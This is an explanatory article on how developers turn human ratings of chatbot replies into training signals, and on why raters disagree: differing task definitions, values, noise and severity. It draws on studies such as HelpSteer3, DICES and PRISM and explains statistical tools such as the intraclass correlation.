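# Combining human ratings of AI outputs when raters understand the task differently

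## How human ratings become a training signal

AI developers pay people, called raters, to judge what their models write, and they use these judgments to train and test the models. Each thing a rater judges is an item, such as a chatbot's reply or a pair of replies to one request, and the judgment the rater records is a label. Developers often have several raters judge the same item. When the labels differ, developers usually aggregate them into one label by taking the average or the majority vote.

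Aggregation of this kind treats disagreement between raters as noise, meaning variation that would change if the same rater judged the same item again. Sometimes disagreement is only noise, but raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. It is then much less clear what the average of their answers measures.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, gave human ratings their present importance. It is used for qualities that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as whether a story is engaging.

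Labels come in a few forms. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 raters. The raters scored replies from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a reply gave harmful advice. They also ranked between four and nine replies to the same request. A ranking breaks down into pairwise choices (nine replies make 36 pairs), the form that most reward training uses. Ordinary users also supply labels when they press a thumbs-up button or pick one of two replies.

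The same kinds of judgment are also used in other parts of an AI system. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, list safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which learn from human labels of "safe" and "unsafe", and benchmarks that treat human ratings as correct and score models against them.

### From one label to a trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how ratings become a training signal. The NVIDIA researchers released more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters. Each rater saw a conversation and two possible replies, and chose a number from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but a rater could declare both replies invalid, which removed the item. Three to five raters judged each item independently.

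Suppose four raters give +2, +2, +1 and −1. The procedure keeps the three labels that agree most with each other, here +2, +2 and +1, and discards the fourth. The three average 1.67, which rounds to 2, meaning that the second reply is better. If the closest three labels had been +2, −1 and −1, the procedure would have dropped the whole item because they lie more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues took such a gap as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Three labels of +1, +1 and −1 average to a third, which rounds to 0, a tie. Ties stayed in the published data but were not used in training.

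What remains goes to a reward model, a model that learns from human labels to score outputs. Developers usually make one out of a language model by adding a small final layer that turns a request and a reply into a single number. To connect those numbers with human choices they rely on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathrm{logistic}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

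Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. The chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on A's score minus B's, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three.

Training uses the formula in reverse to infer scores from choices. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the raters' choice and takes its negative logarithm as a penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen reply leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. The program then adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula assumes each item has one underlying strength, which people's choices reflect noisily. The formula has no term for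 who made the choice or how that person understood the question. These are hidden context, meaning that they shaped the label but are missing from the training data. A reward model that learns from pooled choices has to fit a single score for each reply to all of them.

In the last step, the chatbot writes replies to a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 requests and no human labels for this stage of InstructGPT, and added a penalty to stop the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Through the reward model, human labels therefore affect replies that no rater saw. The effect can be large. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 when Wang and colleagues trained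 it against one of their reward models. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the same human pairwise choices.

Much of this feedback now comes from AI models. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares two replies against a written list of principles. In a newer method, somebody (usually another AI model) writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a specific request, and an AI grader checks the reply against it. One rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a request to a museum curator, has "exactly five distinct artifacts" as a hard rule and engaging language as a softer principle. AI feedback is appealing because it is cheaper than human feedback. In the September 2026 edition of the book, a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI label costs less than a cent.

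People still supply labels in several places. According to Lambert, AI-written text has largely replaced human writing as a source of example answers, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI preference labels perform about as well. People are also needed to establish the right answers for benchmarks, and some pipelines send the hardest items to people and the rest to AI graders. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much of the labeling people do. Wang and colleagues cited indirect evidence in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although they had the strongest models. Jafari and colleagues note that around a thousand well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist field, so it matters a good deal whether the few experts who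 label them agree.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI labels is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. The claim about human labels holds only if the variation between raters is noise, which requires that they are all answering the same question.

### What a rater takes the question to be

A task definition is a rater's understanding of the question. It includes the object judged, the criteria, their weights, and the cut-offs for each label. Wang and colleagues instructed their raters to judge only the last reply in a conversation, in the context of what came before. The criteria included correctness and clarity, and raters of computer code also had to consider whether it contained enough explanatory comments. Criteria need weights because a reply can do well on one and badly on another. The guidelines rank overall helpfulness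 first and correctness second, and length matters only when replies tie on everything more important. A cut-off is the threshold for a label. For example, "much better" requires a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale of helpfulness.

The last part is the user whom raters imagine. The same guidelines tell raters to assume that the user is fluent in English, so a reply in English to a question in Chinese loses two points for clarity, while a reply in Japanese loses four. A rater who pictured a user who spoke no English would have no reason to treat the two replies so differently.

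The weight given to each criterion can change while the rest of the task stays the same. When OpenAI's raters labelled replies for InstructGPT's training, their instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the instructions for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same rater could therefore favor a reply that gave a user exactly what they wanted, including something dangerous, during training and mark it down in the final evaluation.

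Most instructions leave some of these parts open, and raters fill them in themselves. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their landlord has kept their deposit, and asks what to do. The chatbot replies, "Write to the landlord and ask for an itemised list of deductions. If you hear nothing within two weeks, file a claim in small-claims court." Two raters have to say whether this reply is helpful, yes or no. The first says yes, because it gives the user two concrete steps. The second says no, because tenancy law differs from place to place and the chatbot didn't ask where the user lives.

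Both raters have read the reply carefully and agree on every fact about it, including that the steps are concrete and the location is missing. Either would give the same label again next week. They weigh concreteness differently and perhaps imagine different users, one a local tenant and the other anyone in the world. The word "helpful" does not settle which of them is right. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position*, noting that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

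Ratings alone don't show whether raters disagreed because they understood the task differently or for another reason, and different kinds of disagreement call for different treatment. The simplest kind is noise, which occurs when a tired rater misreads a sentence or a reply is so close to the cut-off that either label is plausible. Collecting more labels helps because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

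A severity difference is a constant gap between raters' scores. If one rater scores three replies 6, 5 and 3 and another scores them 5, 4 and 2, they still rank the replies in the same order. When raters choose between two replies, the gap has no effect because it lowers both equally. It does affect yes-or-no labels, because the stricter rater will reject some replies that the lenient one passes.

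Raters with different task definitions may rank the same replies differently, and neither asking more people nor asking the same people twice removes this difference. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a repeat test can identify raters whose answers are unstable, including those who have no real opinion and answer only because they must, but a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass it. Finding such raters requires comparing the patterns in different people's labels or talking to the raters.

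Raters may also hold different values, so two people can understand a question identically and still disagree about whether a joke is cruel. Ghafouri and colleagues want to distinguish differences in values from differences in interpretation because they call for different responses. If raters read the question differently, the developer should fix the question, but if they hold different values, it may make sense to train models that behave differently for different people.

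Disagreements about the task are hard to separate from disagreements about values in practice, because people's values also determine how they fill gaps in a task definition. Suppose the developer tells the two deposit raters to assume that the user could live anywhere. If the first rater now changes the label to no, the disagreement was about the task. If the first rater still says yes, because a worried tenant is better off with a plan than with a question, the two disagree about what advice people owe each other, which is a difference in values. It is also a difference in weights, which a longer instruction could overrule. The labels would then agree, but the raters' views would not have changed.

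### What the labels are for

Whether the developer should overrule raters depends on the target, which is what the labels are meant to estimate. The three main kinds of target are a fact, such as whether a reply states the boiling point of ethanol correctly; the application of a rule the developer wrote, such as a ban on financial advice; and the spread of opinion in a population, such as how many people would find a joke offensive.

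*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the way to handle disagreement depends on what the ratings are meant to capture. When raters apply the developer's own rule, they stand in for the developer, who can correct them freely, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to remove careless errors. When they judge a matter of fact, Condorcet's jury theorem can support a majority vote: if three raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, and larger groups do better. This assumes that all the raters are answering the same question and that it has one right answer. When the aim is to measure the spread of opinion, a majority vote is the wrong tool. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, the result to report is 60%, but a majority vote would record only "offensive".

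Coyne also describes a case in which raters decide how a system should behave instead of estimating something. A representative group of people may have the standing to make that decision, much as a legislature does, and how to combine their votes is then a question of fairness more than accuracy.

Developers have not always told raters which of these jobs they are doing. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. But their instructions asked raters to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could read this as a request to apply company policy, a personal standard or the community's standards. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

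Coyne suspects that unclear instructions explain part of the low agreement that RLHF projects often report. Coyne inferred this from reading the instructions and ran no experiment to test it. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, where choosing randomly between two replies would give 50%. We can't tell from this figure alone how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much came from raters understanding the task differently.

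## Why raters with the same instructions judge different things

Researchers have looked for the causes of disagreement in two ways. Some have read disputed items and worked out what could have divided the raters. Others have inferred the rule a rater seems to follow from the labels that rater gave to many items.

### What divides raters of chatbot replies

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read disputed items from two datasets of paired replies, most of them to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared the replies in each of about 10,000 pairs and chose a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's predecessor to HelpSteer3, three to five raters scored each reply separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by subtraction, counting a one-point gap as slight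 and anything larger as significant. They used about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including the high-disagreement pairs that the original release left out.

In one analysis of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets, preferences counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This happened in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, a split that close calls alone would rarely produce.

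The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories. The table shows how often each cause appeared. The columns add up to about 160% because a pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause | A request that divided raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | Pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
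| Length | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A sum in garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
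| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | Why are Latinos privileged? | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | An algorithm from number theory | 14% | 24% |

Before raters can judge a reply, they have to decide what the user asked for. When a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, the chatbot introduced itself as a server and described its strengths in one reply. In another, it showed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both replies fit the words of the request. A rater who expects a talking server and a rater who expects a simulated machine will prefer different replies, even if they agree on every criterion of quality.

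Length and format, the most common causes in HelpSteer2, mostly divide raters because they weigh the same qualities differently. One reply to the necklace question used 356 words and included a numbered list of factors to consider, while another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Whether a rater finds the extra 300 words thorough or tiresome depends on how much they value detail over the user's time. Earlier research found that raters as a group tend to prefer longer replies, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about length, which a group average conceals.

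How technical a rater thinks a reply should be depends on the user they imagine. The person who asked about Schrödinger's cat had overheard the term and wasn't sure what it meant. One reply mentioned the problem Schrödinger saw with the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other referred more simply to the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A rater who imagines a curious beginner has reason to prefer the simpler reply, but one who imagines a physics student may find it not detailed enough.

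Raters who agree that cruelty is bad still have to decide when a chatbot should stop helping and how it should decline. When a user asked about disciplining a pet, one reply rejected all physical discipline and the other listed methods it presented as acceptable. Neither reply to the question about Latinos accepted its premise, but one said that everyone is capable of both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and corrected the user. Such disputes made up a fifth of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes requests from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. The mix of causes therefore depends on what users ask as well as on who the raters are.

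Some causes in the table don't concern the task definition. For example, two people can agree that the user wants a nonsense poem about refried beans, and agree on what makes such a poem good, but still enjoy different poems.

The last row covers errors in the chatbot's replies, such as invented facts. Zhang and colleagues explain that raters may miss such an error, or notice it and disagree about how much it matters. Only a missed error is a rater's mistake, but the percentages combine both cases. They also leave out other kinds of carelessness, because a rater who clicked at random on the necklace question would have produced a disagreement that looked as if it were about length. The figures therefore don't show how much of the disagreement comes from raters' mistakes, although Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite them as evidence that it is less than a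 quarter.

This weakness affects the whole table, because the researchers inferred the causes from the items, not from the raters' own accounts. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 more pairs from each collection, they agreed only moderately. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the whole set of causes had to match. The samples were also small enough that a figure such as 24% could be off by around ten points. The study does show that most diverging pairs contain some difference that could reasonably divide people. That is enough to cast doubt on treating all disagreement as noise, the assumption that Zhang and colleagues went on to test in reward models. Showing that the difference did divide the raters would require questioning them or looking for the same pattern elsewhere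 in their labels.

### Inferring a rater's rule

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, most of them at Apple, looked for such patterns. They preferred this to asking raters for their reasons, which is expensive and often unreliable because people can't always report how they reached a decision. Their method builds an "annotator policy model" for each rater (or "annotator"), a simple rule that predicts which texts that person will call unsafe.

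The first step is to describe every text by the concepts it contains. The researchers had GPT-4o go through BeaverTails, a dataset of requests and replies with safety labels, and list words and phrases relevant to safety. They then removed near-duplicates and merged related entries, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Software marked which concepts occurred in each text, about ten on average. The concepts are meant to be factual, such as whether a text mentions a weapon, and the rater decides whether the mention is harmful. All the policy models start from the same description of a text, so differences between them should come from how each rater interpreted the text.

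The second step fits a rule to one rater's labels. One version adds up evidence:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ says unsafe}) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, c_j\Big), \qquad w_{kj} \ge 0$$

Here c_j is 1 if the text contains concept j and 0 otherwise, w_kj is the weight that rater k appears to give the concept, and b_k is the starting point, which is normally negative after fitting, so that a text counts as safe until there is enough evidence against it. When GPT-4o served as the rater, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "instruction" only 0.27. The other version is a list of conditions, any one of which makes a text unsafe, such as mentioning weaponry or mentioning both substances and harm.

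In both versions, a concept can make a text look more dangerous but never safer. Oesterling and colleagues reason that nobody calls a text safe because it mentions food. This restriction keeps the rules readable, but it makes them a poor fit for a rater who thinks a clear warning can make a risky answer acceptable.

The researchers first tried the method on five AI raters. On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the weighted rules correctly predicted 73% to 82% of each AI rater's labels for texts not used in the fitting. Pairs of AI raters disagreed on 10% to 20% of the texts. For example, they disagreed about a reply explaining that water or floor wax makes a floor slippery, which is true and usually harmless but could help someone plan an accident.

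A rule can predict labels without capturing the reasons for them, so the researchers also created two artificial raters whose policies they knew. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when it played "Alice" and drugs as safe when it played "Bob", then fitted a rule to each set of labels. As expected, the concepts that appeared only in Alice's rule all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons. In another test, an AI model rewrote unsafe texts to remove the concepts a rule relied on. The AI rater's verdict on the rewritten text matched the rule's in most cases.

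These results are encouraging, but the difference between Alice and Bob was large and closely matched the list of concepts. A human rater's policy may depend on something missing from the list, such as sarcasm, and the method would then attribute the labels to whichever listed concept occurred alongside it.

### Raters who judged the whole conversation

For human raters, Oesterling and colleagues used a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study how views of safety vary (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). It contains 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. All 123 raters, who lived in the United States and came from a range of age and ethnic groups, judged every conversation, producing 43,050 labels. Most projects collect three to five labels per item, which is far too few to compare many people on the same material.

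The researchers added concepts such as "model: asks a follow-up question" and "user: asks for advice" because the chatbot's behaviour matters as much as the topic here. They fitted one rule to each person's labels and another to reference labels from trust and safety experts, then looked for conditions that appeared only in that person's rule. They found three kinds of difference from the experts.

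Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered safely. They judged the whole exchange, while the experts' labels concerned only the chatbot's reply. Because raters differed over what they were judging, two people could apply the same safety standards and still give opposite labels.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest, without endorsing or correcting the claim. The experts labeled this kind of deflection as safe, but these raters thought that letting a false or offensive statement pass was itself harmful.

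A third group objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about harmful topics. The chatbot in DICES is often friendly and noncommittal, and asks users to say more where another system might refuse. The experts accepted this too, but this group thought the questions invited users to continue.

These findings are better evidence of which disagreements exist than of how common they are, because the researchers illustrate each pattern with examples and don't report what share of raters it covers. The accuracy figures above come from AI raters, and a rule could fit a person's 350 labels by accident. Some of the disagreement may also come from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues had excluded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but Oesterling and colleagues describe their data as containing all 123.

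### Misunderstanding, ambiguity or values

Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreement into three types because they think each needs a different response. An operational failure means a rater misunderstood the task or did it badly, which calls for better training and quality control. Policy ambiguity means the instructions allow more than one interpretation, so the developer should clarify them. Value pluralism means raters hold different views about what is harmful, and somebody has to decide whose views count.

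They classify judging the whole conversation as an operational failure. That is less obvious from the task as Aroyo and colleagues describe it. The screen highlighted the last turn, which was the part to assess, but the questions beside it were about whether "the conversation" contained harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation. A rater who took that word literally would have judged what the user said as well. Whether this was a misunderstanding or a fair reading of an ambiguous question depends on how clearly the instructions ruled it out, which can't be determined from the labels.

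The border between ambiguity and values is just as uncertain. Oesterling and colleagues treat the dispute over deflection as an ambiguity, since the policy didn't say whether changing the subject is an adequate response. But when they compared demographic groups by fitting a rule to the majority label in each, they used the same flat-Earth conversation as an example of value pluralism. Millennial raters tended to call the chatbot's friendly change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another case, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice. Raters with a college education objected, and raters with no more than a high school education did not. The researchers don't claim that age or education caused these differences.

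Deflection, like the dispute over the deposit advice, can belong to both types. The researchers acknowledge this overlap with the example of a policy that tells a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone making that wording precise has to choose whose idea of equality to write down. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters, and also notes that they interact. For example, people with different backgrounds may interpret an ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways.

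The experts' labels aren't a neutral standard for judging these cases. They show how a trust and safety specialist understood the task, and the specialist also had to decide how to treat deflection. Calling the other raters mistaken is reasonable if the goal is to apply the company's policy and the specialist speaks for the company, but less so if the goal is to learn what the public considers safe. Oesterling and colleagues concede that a rater's view that deflection is inadequate "has merit", and that their models can show what people disagree about but not why.

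### Labels without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label often does not express something the rater actually thinks, although every explanation so far assumes that it does. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, a political scientist who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. He attributed this to people answering without having an opinion. Later psychologists described a milder version, the constructed preference, in which a person has relevant views but forms a judgment only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Changing the order or wording of the questions brings other considerations to mind and can produce a different judgment.

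If this is common among people who rate chatbots, some apparent differences in how raters define the task aren't real. A rater who marks the long necklace answer as better may have no settled view about length and might choose the short one tomorrow.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such reversals in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. Of 683 pairs of closely similar items rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In a broader count of almost 44,000 pairs, reported in their appendix, the share was 55%, so the true rate is uncertain. They then examined 44 cases in which the request, the reply and the chatbot were identical. One rater had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a user's "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye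 West is a good role model.

The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a constructed one. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, including a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one to a real but unsettled view. Like the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, these are outsiders' interpretations. They depend partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, and nobody could imagine one about "Hello". Because the researchers selected the 44 cases for inconsistency, the proportions can't be applied to raters whose scores stayed the same. Some scores may also have changed because PRISM's raters scored replies within conversations, and an identical reply can deserve a different score after a different exchange.

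PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, provides evidence that wording affects ratings. For three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues picked out as equivalent, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. In one pair, both requests were for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The first referred to overriding boron control systems and ignoring alarms, the second to manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave the first 100 and the second 0. The average across all raters fell from 80 to 65, which suggests that the wording moved people in a common direction, and adding raters does not remove such a shift.

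Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median of a measure of inconsistency and simulated majority votes by groups of five. When they drew the groups only from the more consistent half, the verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests, compared with groups drawn from all raters. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable labels make the aggregate verdict more permissive.

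This result supports their argument less than the repeated ratings do, because the measure behind it doesn't compare two ratings of the same item. It divides the variation in a rater's scores for requests on one theme, such as privacy, by the variation expected among the same number of requests drawn at random from everything that person rated. Suppose one rater considers any request that touches on privacy harmful and scores three of them 80, 85 and 90, while another looks at the details and scores them 10, 50 and 95. If the two vary their scores equally across the dataset as a whole, the second comes out as far more inconsistent, even if this person would give the same three scores next month. The second rater is also more permissive on average, which matches what Ghafouri and colleagues found. The flipped majorities could therefore come, at least in part, from two stable definitions of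 harm, one based on the topic of a request and the other on its specifics.

### Telling an improvised label from a different definition

The two explanations predict different results when the same person rates an item again. The rater who called the advice about the withheld deposit unhelpful because the chatbot hadn't asked where the user lived should give the same label a few weeks later. Rewording the item without changing its content shouldn't change the label either. But if the user now names a city and the advice is correct there, the label should change to "helpful". A rater who improvised the first label may instead change it when only the wording changes, and keep it when the location is added.

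The last test is the most informative, because consistency alone can mislead. People may remember and repeat an answer they made up, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between repetitions. A rater who rejects everything is also perfectly consistent. If changing one specific feature reverses one rater's labels on many items but doesn't change another's, at least one of them probably had a standard. Oesterling and colleagues made such edits for their AI raters, and the same design would work with people.

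Some raters will fall between the two descriptions. The rater who scored the answer about Kanye West 87 and later 54 may have judged it first for balance and then for frankness, both sensible criteria. The repetition test would count the difference as noise. But if the rater did switch criteria, each score followed from an understandable reading of the task, and instructions specifying which quality mattered might have made the scores more consistent.

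Developers could run these tests on new labels by having raters judge a small share of items again. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic version would add 5% to 10% to the cost of a project. The tests usually can't be run on existing labels because, as they point out, raters rarely judged the same reply twice in the widely used datasets.

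## Separating noise, severity and differing standards in a table of ratings

Most projects have no repeat labels and no interviews with raters. They have a table with a row for each item, a column for each rater and one score in each cell. Researchers in education, psychology and medicine have worked with such tables for decades, and they usually treat each score as a sum of parts:

$$x_{ijt} = \mu + q_i + s_j + d_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

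Here x_ijt is the score that rater j gives item i on occasion t, and μ is the overall mean. The item term q_i is how far raters as a group place item i above or below that mean. The rater term s_j is how far rater j's scores tend to be above or below other raters' scores, so differences in s_j are differences in severity. The rater-by-item interaction d_ij is the amount rater j adds to or subtracts from item i in particular on every occasion, and the error e_ijt changes from one occasion to the next.

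*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to AI labels. It treats the interaction as a rater's stable departure from the interpretation that raters share. If one rater reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "supportive", the difference appears in the interaction, because it raises the scores of some replies and lowers the scores of others. Raters who share the criteria but set different cut-offs, such as a higher bar for every score, differ mainly in s_j. The error term covers slips, tiredness and day-to-day changes in a rater's criteria.

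A misunderstanding that all the raters share doesn't show up as disagreement. If everyone took "helpful" to mean "long", long replies would have a high q_i, and the ratings would be very reliable but have poor validity.

### Three raters and four replies

Suppose three raters score four replies from 1 to 5.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.67 |
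| Reply 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Reply 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Reply 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Average | 3.50 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.17 |

B is one point stricter than A on every reply, so they differ only in severity. C ranks the replies in the opposite order. The scores might look like this if the replies were listed from longest to shortest, A and B valued detail, and C valued brevity.

To split up the variation, we first calculate what each score would be with no interaction or error. Reply 1 averages 0.5 above the overall mean of 3.17, and C averages 0.33 above it, so C would have given Reply 1 a score of 3.17 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 4. C actually gave it 2, which leaves a residual of −2. For each of the 12 scores, we square the reply's deviation from the mean, the rater's deviation and the residual, then add up each kind of square separately to get three sums of squares. Dividing each sum by its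 degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind it, gives a mean square.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.67 | 9% | 3 | 0.56 |
| Raters | 2.67 | 15% | 2 | 1.33 |
| Residual | 13.33 | 75% | 6 | 2.22 |

The replies account for only 9% because the two orderings partly cancel when averaged. Each rater's scores span three points, but the replies' averages span only one.

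Two-thirds of the residual comes from C and the rest from A and B. A and B agree perfectly about the order, but C's scores pulled the averages away from theirs. C's larger share doesn't make C wrong, because if two more raters scored like C, C would be in the majority and A and B would have the larger residuals.

### What a second rating adds

The residual contains both interaction and error, and one score per cell can't separate them. C's −2 might reflect a settled view of Reply 1 or a slip. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that if the interaction and the error are independent draws from normal distributions, their sum behaves exactly like one draw from a wider normal distribution. Adding raters or items doesn't help, since each new cell also has only one score.

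Repeat ratings help separate error from interaction. Suppose all three raters score the replies again a month later, having forgotten their first scores. Half the squared difference between the two scores in each cell, averaged over all cells, estimates the error variance. If everyone repeats their scores, the estimate is 0 and all the residual variance, 2.22, is interaction. But suppose that, after the same first table, A and B repeat their scores while C now gives 5, 4, 3, 2. The estimated error variance is then 0.83, and the estimated interaction variance is only 0.14.

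With repeat ratings, researchers can also report how well raters agree with themselves, separately from how well they agree with each other. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlations under the Random Factorial Design* gives the formulas. In the first case, C's repeat ratings would match perfectly but still differ from everyone else's.

Chew and colleagues had something close to repeat ratings in the VariErr dataset. Four raters labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, the same raters judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

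The results depended on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted any label that differed from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs than on others. When they counted only labels that the rater later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs. So raters often departed from the consensus on these pairs but stood by what they had written, which suggests stable differences in interpretation. But the researchers used the labels themselves to identify the ambiguous pairs, which may have produced some of this pattern. Accepting an old explanation is also easier than choosing the same label again, because a rater may find two explanations reasonable.

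The study also proposes a way to tell whether a task has one shared truth or several. It models the chance that one rater accepts another's label and measures how much that chance varies between items, raters and pairs of raters. If it varies mostly between items, some items are hard for everyone and a single truth is plausible. If it varies mostly between raters, or if certain pairs keep accepting each other's labels, the raters may hold different standards. The test needs more raters than the four in VariErr, who form only six pairs.

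### Coefficients of agreement

Most studies reduce the table to a single number. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, gave its versions the names still in use. ICC(2,1) is the reliability of one rater's score when the raters are a random sample from a larger pool, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k raters:

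$$\mathrm{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_v^2} \qquad \mathrm{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + (\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_v^2)/k}$$

The variances belong to the items (q), the raters (s) and the residual (v), which combines interaction and error. ICC(2,k) is normally higher because averaging shrinks everything except the item variance. For n items, the estimate of ICC(2,1) from the mean squares is

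$$\frac{MS_q - MS_v}{MS_q + (k-1)\,MS_v + \frac{k}{n}(MS_s - MS_v)}$$

For A and B alone, the mean squares are 3.33 for replies, 2 for raters and 0 for the residual, so ICC(2,1) is 3.33/4.33, or about 0.77. With C included, it is −1.67/4.33, or about −0.38.

A share of variance can't be negative. Liljequist and colleagues describe a negative ICC as a bad estimate, which can happen by chance when there are few items. But more replies wouldn't fix this estimate as long as C kept reversing the order. The model treats interactions as independent draws, but C's residuals run in the opposite direction to those of A and B.

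Cohen's kappa compares two raters who sort items into categories:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

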